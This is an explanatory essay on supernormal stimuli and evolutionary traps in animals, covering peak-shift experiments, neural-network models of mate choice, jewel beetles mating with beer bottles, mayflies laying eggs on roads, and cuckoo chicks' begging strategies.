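In 1975 Huff, Sherman and Cohn trained some rats to respond to noise at 87 decibels but not at 78, and others to do the opposite. In both groups, responding increased from the unrewarded level to the rewarded one and kept increasing beyond it, so rats rewarded at 78 decibels responded even more to quieter noise. An exaggerated stimulus must therefore lie further than the normal one from whatever the animal learned to reject, but it need not be bigger or louder.

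If the model is right, the preference for exaggerated signals doesn't require a difference in total intensity. Ghirlanda and Enquist proposed a test with two lamps, in which the animal earns a reward when the left lamp is dim and the right one bright, but not when the two are swapped. Both arrangements give the same total light, but the response should keep growing as the experimenter makes the lamps more unequal in the rewarded direction.

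### Why colour preferences stop

Hanson's pigeons did not prefer light ever further from the unrewarded wavelength, although a score that keeps climbing predicts that they would. This is because changing the wavelength mostly moves stimulation from some receptors to others and adds little overall, since each receptor responds best to one wavelength and less to those on either side. As the wavelength changes, the stimulus therefore follows a curve in the space of receptor activities, and this curve soon bends away from the straight line.

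With many evenly spaced receptors of this sort, each overlap in the score becomes a bell-shaped curve. The score is then the difference between two bells of equal height, the version of Spence's sum that puts Hanson's shifts in the right order. The same rule therefore produces a steady climb for loudness, which bell-shaped curves alone cannot produce, and a slightly displaced peak for colour.

Experiments on many animals support the distinction. In *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed work on insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including people. When a change only rearranged a constant amount of stimulation, responses peaked close to familiar stimuli and were not much stronger than responses to the familiar stimuli themselves. When the change raised or lowered intensity, responses often rose steadily, and some novel stimuli drew considerably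 stronger responses than familiar ones. Learned and inherited responses followed much the same pattern. They also found no difference in principle between what psychologists call peak shift and what ethologists call supernormal stimulation.

The effect can be slight for colour, as it was in a recent experiment on bumblebees. Strang and Muth (2023), in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, trained bees on artificial flowers whose colours ran from green to blue in six steps. Flowers of the third colour held sugar water, and those of the sixth held plain water. In a test without rewards, the 31 bees visited the second colour about as often as the third. Strang and Muth call this a weak peak shift. It is arguably closer to an area shift as defined by Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues (2019) in *Endless forms of sexual selection*, where the peak of the response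 curve stays in place but the curve leans away from the unrewarded side.

For gulls, a larger egg is something like a more intense stimulus because its image covers more of the retina, whereas a change from brown to green mostly rearranges the stimulation. That may be why the gulls' preference for size extended so far beyond the natural range. Their preference for more intense stimuli had limits, though. Gulls consistently picked the lighter of two grey dummies, but they did not reliably pick a white one over darker shades.

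### A network that chooses mates

In 1993 the zoologists Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak used an artificial neural network to argue that preferences like these could explain extravagant male ornaments, such as very long tails. Their model female had a six-by-six grid of retinal cells. Each retinal cell fed ten hidden cells, which fed a single output cell, making 370 connections in all. A cell multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and passes the total through an S-shaped curve. The output represented the female's readiness to accept a male.

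The males were crude birds made of black squares, with tails two squares long in the right species and one square long in the wrong species. Enquist and Arak trained the network by a procedure that imitated natural selection, until it accepted males of the right species and rejected the others. It then responded even more strongly to birds with tails longer than two squares. According to the Down To Earth magazine report *Turning on the sexually fastidious female*, Enquist and Arak concluded that any system for recognising signals has such biases, and that these can lead to longer tails even when long tails threaten the males' survival.

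In a study published in 1998, Kamo, Takuya Kubo and Yoh Iwasa could not reproduce the central result. Kamo later included the study in a doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Models in Evolutionary Ecology* (2000). They used a network of the same design and trained it with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly copies the best performers with random changes. Twenty networks started with random weights. In each generation, every network saw 150 images: 50 of the right bird and 50 of the wrong one, in varying positions and orientations, and 50 drawn from a fixed set of 20 random patterns. A network gained a point for accepting the right bird and lost one for accepting anything else. The algorithm then made two copies of each of the ten best networks, and every weight had a one-in-ten chance of mutating.

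After 10,000 generations, the networks accepted the right bird 98.1% of the time and the wrong one 2.6% of the time. They also accepted a bird with a three-square tail quite often, but reliably less often than the right bird. Kamo and colleagues then added grey squares to make tails of intermediate length, in case they had missed a small shift in the peak, but acceptance was still highest at exactly two squares.

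The thesis goes too far in calling the 1993 result completely wrong, because Enquist and Arak had not described their training in enough detail for anyone to repeat it exactly. Kamo offers several possible reasons for the disagreement, including that Enquist and Arak stopped training too early, selected less strictly or used different random patterns. The patterns did matter. The standard ones had five to eight black squares, so a network could not succeed by only counting squares. When Kamo and colleagues used patterns with only two, the networks accepted birds with extra-long wings nearly as often as the right bird. Staddon's argument would lead us to expect this, since hardly anything in training now counted against extra black squares. But the networks still preferred the two-square tail when Kamo and colleagues left out the random patterns, so the patterns cannot fully explain the disagreement.

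Part of the answer may be how a retina registers length. Extending the tail from one square to two blackens one cell, and extending it to three blackens a different cell. Going further along the line from the wrong bird to the right one would require making the second square blacker than black, not adding a third. A linear scorer trained on the two birds in a single position would give the third square no weight. The networks were trained on the birds in many positions, so they learned something about every cell, but the simple proof that the score keeps growing does not apply to a longer tail.

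Kamo's explanation is that the networks add a positive and a negative gradient, as Spence suggested. This explanation works only if the negative gradient has flattened by the time the tail is two squares long. Otherwise the peak would have moved, even if by too little to show up in quarter-square steps.

The same thesis contains a clearer example of an untrained preference. Kamo and Iwasa built a network with 37 inputs, one for each semitone over three octaves. They trained it to accept single notes with the higher harmonics found in natural sounds, and to reject noise. They then played it pairs of pure notes. Of 50 networks trained separately, 46 responded more on average to consonant pairs, such as a fifth, than to dissonant ones. The notes of a consonant pair tend to occur together among the harmonics of a single sound, so these pairs overlapped more with what the networks had learned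 to accept.

### Were the models too simple?

Dawkins and Guilford (1995) criticized these models in *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?* They argued that networks with so few units may differ from real recognition systems in important ways, and that the networks' responses to exaggerated signals may not closely resemble peak shift or supernormal responses in animals. They did not object to more sophisticated networks that reproduce known properties of vision.

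Bullock and Cliff (1996), in *Modelling Biases and Biasing Models*, showed how easily a model's set-up can produce its result. They rebuilt a network that Enquist and Arak had used to try to explain why so many animal signals are symmetrical. The network had 147 colour receptors and 15 hidden cells, and it evolved together with a patterned signal that it had to recognise in nine positions and four orientations. Symmetrical patterns appeared. Bullock and Cliff then used sixteen orientations instead of four, because animals see objects at every angle. The patterns turned into patches of nearly uniform, bold colour, even when the signals had started with perfect left-right symmetry. The supposed preference for complex symmetry had come from rotating the signals in quarter turns.

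Bullock and Cliff attributed the bold colours partly to the way the model's mutations pushed colours to their limits, and partly to a tendency of simple networks to favour extreme inputs. They regarded both as flaws. But the linear scorer predicts a tendency to favour extremes, and Enquist and Arak thought real animals might share it. Only by comparing the networks with animals can researchers tell whether this tendency is an artefact.

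Ghirlanda and Enquist (1998), in *Artificial neural networks as models of stimulus control*, made that comparison by training standard layered networks on the tasks that experimenters had set for animals, then testing the networks on the same new stimuli as the animals. The networks reproduced the animals' generalisation gradients, peak shift and reactions to intensity. This answers Dawkins and Guilford better than any argument about mate choice could, because the experimenters knew what the animals had learned.

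A model can still fit familiar results because its designers had them in mind, so in *How training and testing histories affect generalization* (2007), Ghirlanda and Enquist tried a simple network on findings it was not designed to explain. The network reproduced both the change in peak shift after "errorless" training, in which the animal hardly ever responds to the unrewarded stimulus, and the effect on peak shift of testing without rewards.

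The overlap rule also gets some things wrong, as Ghirlanda and Enquist acknowledged in 1999. Animals trained on a tilted line generalise smoothly to other tilts, although the lines overlap only near the middle. The rule also only partly explains why an animal that already knows that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. The first problem might disappear if the model included the brain's early processing of edges and angles. That would make the model more complex, as its critics wanted, but it would also be harder to predict which direction counts as exaggeration.

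Kamo later took the opposing view on mate choice. In *The evolution of signal form*, Kamo, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) argued that biases in how receivers recognise signals can drive the evolution of costly, exaggerated ones. Lindsay and colleagues go further and suggest that such a bias may be the appropriate null model of sexual selection, the explanation to rule out before concluding that an ornament advertises good genes.

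## Jewel beetles and beer bottles

A gull encounters a giant green egg only if someone brings one to its nest, but male jewel beetles in Western Australia encountered something comparable in the empty beer bottles that passing drivers threw onto the roadside. *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983), a two-page note by the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz, describes the beetles' behavior, which has become a standard example of an evolutionary trap.

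In September 1981 the two men were searching for insects along dirt roads near Dongara when they saw a large male beetle trying to mate with a stubbie, a squat brown bottle of about 370 millilitres. It held on when they shook the bottle. They then found three more stubbies, two of which also had males on them. This order of events comes from *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name*, a retelling by the radio station KUNC that quotes the note at several points. Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle* instead describes two males landing at the start.

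Gwynne and Rentz next set four stubbies side by side on open ground, where flying males could see them. Two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour, and the researchers saw six males in all mount stubbies. No male left until the researchers removed it. One stayed on while ants bit the soft parts of its everted genitals.

Females of the species are golden brown, bigger than the males, and covered in small dimples. Stubby beer bottles of the time were a similar brown and had a band of small bumps near the base. Gwynne and Rentz concluded that the males mistook the bottles for very large females. Beer was not the attraction, because the bottles had long been dry and the males did not gather at the neck.

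They called the beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli*, as most later accounts do. Bellamy and Weir (2008), in *The reinstatement of Julodimorpha saundersii Thomson 1879*, restored the name *J. saundersii* for the western beetles, which an 1892 catalogue had merged with *bakewelli* without giving a reason. Their entry for the species, which Plazi's *Julodimorpha saundersii Thomson, 1879* reproduces, identifies it as the beetle on the bottles.

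### What the note did not test

Several retellings attribute claims to the note that it doesn't contain. *How to disarm an evolutionary trap* (Robertson and Blumstein, 2019) cites it for the claim that males mobbed bottles while ignoring fertile females nearby. But Gwynne and Rentz put out only bottles, so the males never had to choose between a bottle and a live female.

Such a test could have favoured either the bottle or the female. Bellamy and Weir report Allen Sundholm's observation that males in this genus fly to females that sit in foliage and release pheromones (chemical signals to a mate). A bottle has the female's colour and is larger than she is, but it lacks her scent. The males' refusal to leave the bottles doesn't show that bottles attract them more strongly, because a male on a real female presumably finishes mating at some point, whereas a male on a bottle may never reach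 whatever normally makes him stop. A supernormal stimulus has to draw a stronger response than the natural one, so the stubbie is a likely but unproven example.

The two men proposed colour and bumps as the cues because bottles and female beetles shared them, but they did not test the cues separately with a smooth brown bottle or a bumpy green one. The mayfly researchers near Budapest did make this kind of comparison, using patches of plastic, foil and cloth.

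The largest additions in later accounts concern the beetle population. A Fields Institute talk abstract, *Modelling Darwinian Algorithms and Evolutionary Trap Dynamics*, states that littered bottles led to "significant population decline" in the 1980s. KUNC reports that so many males died in the sun that the brewers noticed. The original note, as quoted by Australian Geographic, warned only that bottles "could potentially" interfere with mating. When Gwynne and Rentz won an Ig Nobel Prize for the work in 2011, a Scientific American blog post observed that nobody had studied any effect on beetle numbers. A serious decline seems unlikely. *Fluoro orange the new red light symbol for randy beetles* (Mitchell, 2016) reports that the bottles were not thought to threaten the species, because it has vast areas of bush without any. The bottles also killed only males, and losing them matters less if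 each remaining male can mate with several females.

### How a trap forms

An evolutionary trap forms when people change an environment faster than the animals in it can adapt. The idea began with habitat choice, and Schlaepfer and colleagues applied it to any decision an animal makes about its behaviour or life history. *Ecological novelty and the emergence of evolutionary traps* (Robertson, Rehage and Sih, 2013) extended it across a wide range of behaviours and identified introduced species as a leading cause. A trap can form without anyone intending it, as when brewers made stubbies that happened to attract beetles. By contrast, natural selection has shaped some parasites' signals to exploit their hosts.

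Simple arithmetic shows why a response that served an animal well can start to harm it. Let q be the share of objects giving the cue that are true targets, such as females. Responding brings a benefit B if the target is true and costs C if it is false, so the average payoff per object is

q · B − (1 − q) · C.

Suppose responding to a true target gains the animal B = 10 units of fitness and responding to a false one loses it C = 5 (both numbers are invented). If 90% of the objects are true targets, responding yields an average of 9 − 0.5 = 8.5. If the animal behaves the same way when only 10% are true targets, the average is 1 − 4.5 = −3.5, and it would do better to ignore the cue and get nothing. Responding breaks even when the share of true targets, q, is C/(B + C), which is one third here.

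A trap is worst when the bad option is also the more attractive one. Suppose a female and a bottle are both in view, and a male gains 10 by choosing the female but loses 5 by choosing the bottle. Choosing the bottle leaves him 15 worse off than choosing the female. A male that cannot tell them apart chooses correctly half the time and averages 2.5, while one that prefers the bottle always gets −5.

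The more attractive false targets are, the fewer it takes to do harm, because the harm depends on the share of true targets among the objects the animal approaches. If one object in ten is a bottle and the rest are females, a male would have to be 18 times as likely to approach a given bottle as a given female before responding did more harm than good. If half the objects are bottles, he would only have to be twice as likely. This makes exaggerated false targets dangerous in the wild, because an animal that learns or evolves to tell two things apart can come to prefer something more extreme than either.

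A male also loses far more if he stays on a bottle until somebody lifts him off than if he gives up after a minute. If this persistence raised C from 5 to 90, responding would break even only when nine in ten targets were true ones.

According to Robertson and Blumstein, some songbirds find large nest boxes the most attractive but raise fewer young in them, and the suggested remedy is boxes of intermediate size. They also point out that an attractive trap can be hard to spot because it draws in animals from better habitat, and these newcomers mask the deaths.

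An animal cannot protect itself by becoming wary of everything that resembles the cue. According to a National Geographic article on these traps (2013), rejecting some cues would be disastrous, and animals are less likely to reject a trap that resembles one of them. A male jewel beetle that avoided everything brown and shiny would presumably leave no offspring.

The bottle does the beetle little direct harm. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* cites the 1983 note when discussing neutral objects, which harm an animal only by wasting its time and energy. The review sorts first encounters by whether the object is good, bad or neutral and whether the animal approaches, avoids or ignores it. *Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory* (Pollack, Munson and colleagues, 2022) uses the same three responses to predict which animals will make mistakes in novel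 conditions, and how severe the mistakes will be. Its method is signal detection theory, the mathematics of deciding whether an uncertain signal is real, which includes the payoff rule.

### Mayflies and polarised light

Water insects that lay their eggs on roads and other artificial surfaces are a much better-measured case than the beetle. In *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection*, Hale, Colombo and colleagues (2019) call these insects perhaps the most compelling examples of ecological traps.

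It may seem odd that a road could look more like water than water does, but the optics are fairly simple. If H and V are the amounts of horizontally and vertically polarised light coming off a surface, the degree of horizontal polarisation is

d = (H − V) / (H + V).

At a suitable angle, the glare from any smooth, non-metallic surface is almost entirely horizontal. Some light also enters the material and scatters back out, and this light is a mixture that dilutes the glare. Suppose that the glare contributes 10 units of H and none of V. If a stream returns 3 units of each from its bed and from particles in the water, then d = 10/16, or about 63%. Dark asphalt absorbs most of what enters it. If it returns half a unit of each, d = 10/11, or 91%. A white surface that returned 50 units of each would fall to 9%. (All the amounts are invented.)

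This fits the landing counts from Budapest, where mayflies swarmed onto shiny black plastic but not onto white. In half a minute, 166 landed on the black patch. If each had been a different female with a full load of eggs, they would have brought 1 to 1.5 million eggs. The true number was surely lower, since the same insect can land twice and some may not have been females carrying eggs.

The payoff rule gives a different result for a female mayfly that lays only once. She loses her eggs if she lays nowhere, so laying on a false target leaves her no worse off. With C = 0, responding yields 10q, which is positive even if nine tenths of the polarising surfaces in the valley are roads. Selection therefore cannot favour mayflies that stop responding to polarised light, only those that are better at telling water from asphalt, and their eyes may not be capable of that.

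Street lamps make the problem worse by adding a second proxy. Robertson, Campbell and colleagues (2017), in *The interface of ecological novelty and behavioral context*, explain that flying insects navigate by the moon, which artificial lights resemble. The lamps can therefore draw insects away from a river, and their light becomes polarised when it reflects off the asphalt below, making the road look like a pond. Robertson and Blumstein say the effect of light pollution on whole populations of aquatic insects is unknown, despite the evidence about individual insects.

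Hale and colleagues' experiments show why a preference for an apparently bad site is not enough to establish a trap. The researchers put 25 to 30 adult midges at a time in a cage with dishes of different water and counted the clusters of eggs in each dish after 48 hours. Given water from four urban wetlands, females preferred the sites with more metal pollution, but this did not detectably reduce the survival of their eggs and larvae. In tests with salty water, females partly avoided the saltiest dishes but still laid some eggs in them, and fewer of those eggs hatched and fewer larvae reached adulthood.

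### Ways out of a trap

Robertson and Blumstein report that an evolutionary trap wiped out one population of Edith's checkerspot butterfly, and that another destroyed one of the last two populations of the Be'er Sheva fringe-fingered lizard. People had planted trees in the lizard's preferred habitat, which gave its predators somewhere to perch. Robertson and Blumstein searched 594 papers and found 43 with evidence that animals chose a worse option at least as readily as a better one. These papers covered 100 species, about half of which were threatened with extinction, compared with 12% of birds, 20% of mammals and 41% of amphibians. They concede that biologists may simply have been studying rare animals when they came across the traps.

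Learning is the fastest way to escape an evolutionary trap, but it isn't always possible. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* gives the example of frogs that lay their eggs in a pond and leave. If the pond dries up early and the tadpoles die, the mother never finds out. A trap can also be rewarding in the short run. Gannets that follow fishing boats get an easy meal of discarded fish, but the fish is poor food for their chicks. To escape, the gannets would have to learn to avoid boats that keep feeding them.

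Australian predators can learn to avoid the poisonous cane toad, an introduced species, if they survive their first encounter with one. *Comparative cognition for conservationists* (Greggor, Clayton and colleagues, 2014) describes how the planigale, a small marsupial, learns to leave toads alone after swallowing a dose of poison too small to kill it. The northern quoll, a larger marsupial, can learn this too, but it usually dies first because it attacks big toads. Researchers therefore fed captive quolls small dead toads coated with a chemical that causes nausea. After release, the trained quolls avoided live toads and survived. *Introduced species as evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Sherman and colleagues, 2005) had already argued for helping native species live alongside invaders that people cannot realistically remove.

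A population can also escape through genetic variation, if some members respond less strongly to the cue or suffer less from it. Red-bellied black snakes persist among cane toads partly because individuals with smaller jaws cannot swallow a toad big enough to poison them, but the other snakes die. Greggor and colleagues note that snakes have suffered heavier losses than planigales, and that learning preserves more of a population's genetic diversity than this kind of selection does.

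Selection may act too late once a population has fallen below what Schlaepfer and colleagues call a critical size. Pelletier and Coltman (2018) report in *Will human influences on evolutionary dynamics in the wild pervade the Anthropocene?* that large populations of laboratory yeast adapted in about 25 generations, fast enough to avoid extinction. For an animal that breeds once a year, 25 generations would take 25 years, though yeast is only a rough guide to animals. However, the computer model in *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* (2012) suggests that rapid evolution may protect many populations. In that model, extinction was more likely when people degraded habitat that the animals already used than when people added new trap habitat.

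Evolutionary escapes are hard to confirm in the wild, because an animal can change its behaviour or its body without genetic change. Pelletier and Coltman cite an analysis of more than 1,600 records of trait changes in wild species affected by urbanisation. Only 32% of the records included any information on whether the change was genetic.

The remaining option is for people to change the cue or the object that carries it. White grid lines on solar panels break up the polarised reflection and stop aquatic insects from laying eggs there, and lamps at the foot of a bridge keep the insects near the river and away from the road above. Sometimes moving the trap is easier. Endangered bark beetles lay eggs in logs that later go to the sawmill, and Robertson and Blumstein cite an estimate that storing the logs away from the beetles would raise their reproductive success by 5% to 23%. KUNC reports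 that a manufacturer stopped making its electric-fence insulators red after hummingbirds in the American Midwest mistook them for flowers and died touching them.

KUNC, like many others, presents the beer bottle as a success of the same kind, in which brewers removed the bumps to save the beetles. Anthony Desmond, a district manager for the state's parks department, told Mitchell that stubbies were now mostly darker and lacked the bumps, but he called it a rumour that the Swan Brewery had changed them for the beetles' sake. Robertson and Blumstein go beyond the evidence when they say that the new design freed the males to return to females, because the 1983 note had not shown that the males were neglecting them. It is also unclear which cue mattered, because the colour and the texture changed together.

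The males' preference persisted after the old bottles were gone. Mitchell reported in January 2016 that rangers putting up road signs in Kalbarri National Park the year before had seen dozens of males trying to mate with fluorescent orange traffic cones, vehicle indicators and safety vests. Desmond guessed that the material reflects light much as a female's wing cases do. If so, colour may be enough to attract males without any bumps, but the rangers were still planning a study to find out. An entomologist had photographed another male on a piece of orange peel in August 1981, a month before Gwynne and Rentz found their first bottle.

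## Cuckoo chicks and their foster parents

Cuckoo chicks, unlike the beer bottles that trapped beetles by accident, have evolved to make other birds feed them. A female common cuckoo takes one egg from the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler, and lays her own in its place, all in less than ten seconds. Her chick hatches first. Within hours, while still naked and blind, it pushes the other eggs and any chicks out of the nest. The foster parents feed it for about 20 days in the nest and for two more weeks after it leaves, although it grows to six times their weight. In *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, Davies (1999) counts the hosts' reproductive success from such a nest as zero.

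The proxy that host parents respond to is begging by chicks in their nest. When the nest has no cuckoo, these chicks are the parents' own, so feeding them raises the parents' fitness.

In 1979 the zoologists Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species*, asked why hosts are so good at detecting cuckoo eggs and so bad at detecting cuckoo chicks. They suggested that the chick might be a supernormal stimulus that its hosts cannot resist, because it is huge, has a brighter red mouth than the hosts' own chicks, and begs intensely. If so, each of these exaggerated features should make parents bring more food, and a cuckoo should get more than an ordinary brood does, but neither prediction held for reed warblers.

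### One chick that sounds like a brood

Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble tested the effect of size by replacing reed warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick as heavy as a cuckoo. The warblers fed it less than they would a cuckoo, and about as much as a single warbler chick. In *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo (Cuculus canorus)*, Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999) tested the effect of the cuckoo's red mouth by reddening the mouths of some chicks in the nests of robins, dunnocks and reed warblers. These chicks got no more food than their nestmates, and reddening the mouths of whole reed warbler broods had no effect on feeding.

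The calls did affect how much the warblers fed a chick. A single reed warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second and a whole brood about 3.6 times, but a single cuckoo chick calls about 5.6 times. When the researchers played cuckoo calls from a loudspeaker beside a lone blackbird or thrush chick, the warblers fed it as much as they would a cuckoo. Recordings of a warbler brood had the same effect.

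In *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation*, Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999) then worked out the rule that the parents follow when feeding chicks. They changed the number of chicks in nests, measured the chicks' begging in a laboratory, and counted the parents' feeding visits. Reed warblers combine the total area of open mouths they see with the rate of calling they hear. Together, the two signals indicate the chicks' need more accurately than either does alone.

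A simple rule of this kind would be

F = a · G + b · C,

where F is the feeding rate, G the area of open mouths, C the number of calls per second, and a and b the weights the parents give to each. Suppose that each warbler chick in a brood of four shows one unit of mouth, that the cuckoo shows two, and that both weights are 1 (all these numbers are invented, but the call rates are the measured ones). The brood then scores 4 + 3.6 = 7.6, and the cuckoo scores 2 + 5.6 = 7.6. A cuckoo that called only as fast as a brood would score 5.6, about a quarter less.

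The cuckoo therefore exaggerates one signal to make up for a deficit in the other, and the combined signal is ordinary. Its foster parents feed it at about the same rate as an average brood of their own, though for longer. They can work harder, at least for a while, and do so when experimenters add chicks to a normal brood. Kilner told Sridhar (2017), in *Revisiting Kilner et al. 1999*, that the team had wondered whether cuckoos had a special trick for extracting care, and found that they "just tap into the existing rules."

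Whether a cuckoo chick is supernormal depends partly on the comparison. Grim and Honza (2001), in *Does supernormal stimulus influence parental behaviour of the cuckoo's host?*, found that reed warblers brought more food to a cuckoo chick than to a single reed warbler chick of the same size, which makes the cuckoo supernormal by that standard. But reed warblers usually raise several chicks at once, so the natural stimulus for their feeding response is a brood, and the cuckoo only matches that. Its call rate is the only part of its display that clearly exceeds the natural range.

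A cuckoo has good reasons to imitate a brood instead of one extremely hungry chick. Extra food does a single chick little good once it is full, so selection has done little to favour parents that keep responding as one chick begs harder, whereas four chicks can use far more food. Davies adds that a cuckoo may not benefit from pushing its hosts to a feeding rate they have not evolved to sustain, because it depends on them for weeks. Grim and Honza saw possible signs of strain. The prey that warblers brought got longer as the cuckoo grew, then shorter once it outweighed an average brood, perhaps because the parents had become less choosy in trying to keep up.

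A warbler chick would gain less from calling this fast, because it would do all the extra calling itself but share the extra food with its siblings. That may help keep begging a fairly reliable proxy in nests without a cuckoo.

### False mouths and unfamiliar listeners

The Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo lives in Asia, and its chick uses a visual signal to make up for having only one mouth. In *Yellow wing-patch of a nestling Horsfield's hawk cuckoo Cuculus fugax induces miscognition*, Tanaka, Morimoto and Ueda (2005) describe a patch of bare yellow skin on each of the chick's wings, very close in colour to the inside of its mouth. The chick displays a patch when a foster parent arrives with food, and so appears to have more than one mouth.

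These patches could also be supernormal in the stricter sense. Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues (2011), in *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos*, modelled how birds see the chicks and found the patches more visible than the mouths of the host's own chicks. The patches also differed in hue, mostly because they reflect more ultraviolet light. Tanaka and colleagues point out that earlier tests of mouth colour had ignored bird vision. The null results with reddened mouths may therefore be weak evidence about the ultraviolet part of the signal. But nobody had yet tested whether the extra visibility brings extra food.

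If cuckoo calls were irresistible to parent birds in general, they should also work on species that cuckoos seldom parasitize. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, tested these calls on barn swallows in north-eastern China. Cuckoos there mainly parasitize Oriental reed warblers, laying in about one in six of their nests. An earlier survey of 349 swallow nests found no cuckoos, though the researchers later found one case a year in a nearby village.

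The researchers placed a speaker near swallow nests that held chicks 12 or 13 days old, and filmed the parents for an hour at a time. They began with silence, then played the calls of swallow chicks and cuckoo chicks in random order. Most of the cuckoo recordings came from chicks in reed warbler nests, but in 2023 they also used one of a cuckoo raised by swallows. Male swallows made fewer visits during both kinds of cuckoo call than during swallow calls or silence, and females made fewer during the calls of warbler-raised cuckoos. The researchers had expected cuckoo calls to increase feeding.

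The drop is good evidence against a universal effect, but the experiment is a limited test of what a cuckoo could get from swallows. The swallows' own chicks were in the nest throughout, whereas a real cuckoo would have removed them. The recordings of the swallow-raised cuckoo came from a single 20-day-old chick. The cuckoo calls were also a few decibels quieter than the swallow calls. The swallow calls did not consistently change how often parents came, so it is unclear whether extra begging of any kind would make barn swallows work harder in this set-up.

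Some species respond to the calls of parasites they do not host. Tian and colleagues cite an experiment in which red-winged blackbirds brought more food in response to cuckoo calls than to the calls of a cowbird that parasitises them. These blackbirds are American and do not host common cuckoos. Calls of another cowbird species increased feeding by great tits, which it does not parasitise. So a signal that evolved to work on one species may succeed, fail or backfire on another, depending on that species' rule for feeding its young.

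Cuckoos do adjust their calls to particular hosts. Butchart, Kilner and colleagues (2003) found that common cuckoos from the nests of four host species called at different rates, although the structure of their notes did not follow that of the hosts' chicks. The chicks of some cuckoo species can learn calls. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos, which normally hatch with calls like those of fairy-wrens. When researchers moved newly hatched chicks to thornbill nests, their calls gradually came to resemble those of young thornbills. *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* reports that the cuckoos sounded much like the young of their main host but showed little or no specific resemblance to those of secondary hosts.

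### Why hosts that reject eggs accept chicks

The cuckoo's begging may explain how much food it gets, but not why the hosts tolerate a chick that looks nothing like their own. Many of the same species throw out odd eggs. They evidently evolved to do so because of cuckoos, since birds that cuckoos cannot use, such as those that nest in holes, rarely do. Cuckoos have in turn evolved eggs that resemble those of their usual hosts. Cuckoo eggs also tend to be larger and more finely speckled than the hosts' own, two features that made Baerends and Drent's dummy egg attractive to gulls.

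Rejecting a cuckoo egg becomes risky once it looks like the host's own. Davies gives the following outcomes for a reed warbler with a normal clutch of four, measured by the number of eggs it has left to raise.

| | No cuckoo egg | Cuckoo egg |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every egg | 4 | 0 |
| Rejects suspicious eggs | 3.6 | 1.75 |

A rejecter picks the wrong egg 30% of the time. If there is a cuckoo egg in the nest, such a mistake costs it the whole brood, and even a correct rejection breaks half an egg on average. If there is no cuckoo egg, it sometimes throws out its own eggs for nothing. If q is the share of nests with a cuckoo egg, rejection pays when

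1.75q + 3.6(1 − q) > 4(1 − q),

that is, when q is above about 19%. Across Britain the figure is about 6%, and reed warblers accept most well-matched eggs. They also adjust to local risk. At Wicken Fen, near Cambridge, the share of nests with cuckoo eggs fell from 22% in 1985 to between 2% and 6% in 1995–1997. The share of nests at which warblers rejected badly matched model eggs fell from 75% to 25%, too quickly for genetic change to be the likely cause.

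Mistaking chicks can do a host much more harm than mistaking eggs. Hosts learn what their eggs look like from the clutches they lay, and in 1993 Arnon Lotem considered what would happen if they learned to recognise their chicks in the same way. A bird that finds a cuckoo's egg in its first clutch also sees its own eggs, so it learns to accept both. But a bird whose first brood is a cuckoo sees only the cuckoo, so it would learn that its young look like cuckoos and reject its own chicks for the rest of its life.

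A simplified version of the argument shows how hard it is for such learning to benefit a bird. Suppose that each brood has the same chance q of being a cuckoo. The chance that a bird learns from its own chicks and later has a cuckoo is (1 − q) · q, which is also the chance that it learns from a cuckoo and later has its own chicks. Correct and mistaken rejections are therefore equally common, whatever the value of q. If abandoning a nest saves effort worth s chicks, a correct rejection gains s, while mistakenly rejecting a brood of four loses 4 − s. Learning is beneficial on average only if s is greater than 2, or half a brood. The saved effort can only help later broods, because the cuckoo has already destroyed the current one. Accepting every chick can easily be the better rule, even though it sometimes means raising a cuckoo.

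The ornithologist Tomáš Grim doubts that this explains most real cases. In *Ejecting chick cheats* (2011), he objects that the argument assumes first-time breeders cannot recognise a parasite. In many host species, they often reject foreign eggs. In *The evolution of nestling discrimination by hosts of parasitic birds* (2006), Grim proposed that hosts rarely meet cuckoo chicks, partly because they have already thrown out many of the eggs. A good defence against eggs thus weakens selection for a defence against chicks. In the formula from the first section, p(x) is small for a cuckoo chick partly because hosts throw out cuckoo eggs.

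Grim's account predicts that chick rejection evolves mainly in hosts that accept cuckoo eggs. Small Australasian warblers called gerygones fit this prediction well. *Application* (Attisano 2026), a summary of several years of field research, reports that fan-tailed gerygones in New Caledonia have never rejected a real cuckoo egg, although it is about 20% larger than their own and a different colour. They do remove cuckoo chicks, usually within a day of hatching, and no one has seen them remove their own by mistake. The cuckoo chicks there have evolved to look like the hosts' chicks. Dunnocks fit the prediction less well. They accept eggs quite unlike their own and also raise the chicks, perhaps because cuckoos started using them too recently for either defence to evolve.

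Dawkins and Krebs had a more general reason to expect hosts to lag behind. The side of an arms race under stronger selection may evolve faster. A common cuckoo chick dies if its hosts don't feed it, whereas a host that raises a cuckoo loses one brood but may breed again, and most hosts never meet a cuckoo.

### Accidental and exploitative decoupling

Roads and beer bottles separated a cue from its benefit by accidental decoupling, since neither was selected for its effect on insects. In exploitative decoupling, a selecting process favours inputs because of the response they trigger. For example, natural selection has favoured begging calls in cuckoo chicks that bring them food.

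The difference affects which inputs an animal meets. If R(x) is its response to an input x, an accident supplies x without regard to R(x). Selection on an exploiter instead favours inputs with a high value of

V(R(x)) − c(x),

where V is what the response is worth to the exploiter and c is the cost of producing the input. A weakness in R that an accident might never expose can therefore become common once something profits from it.

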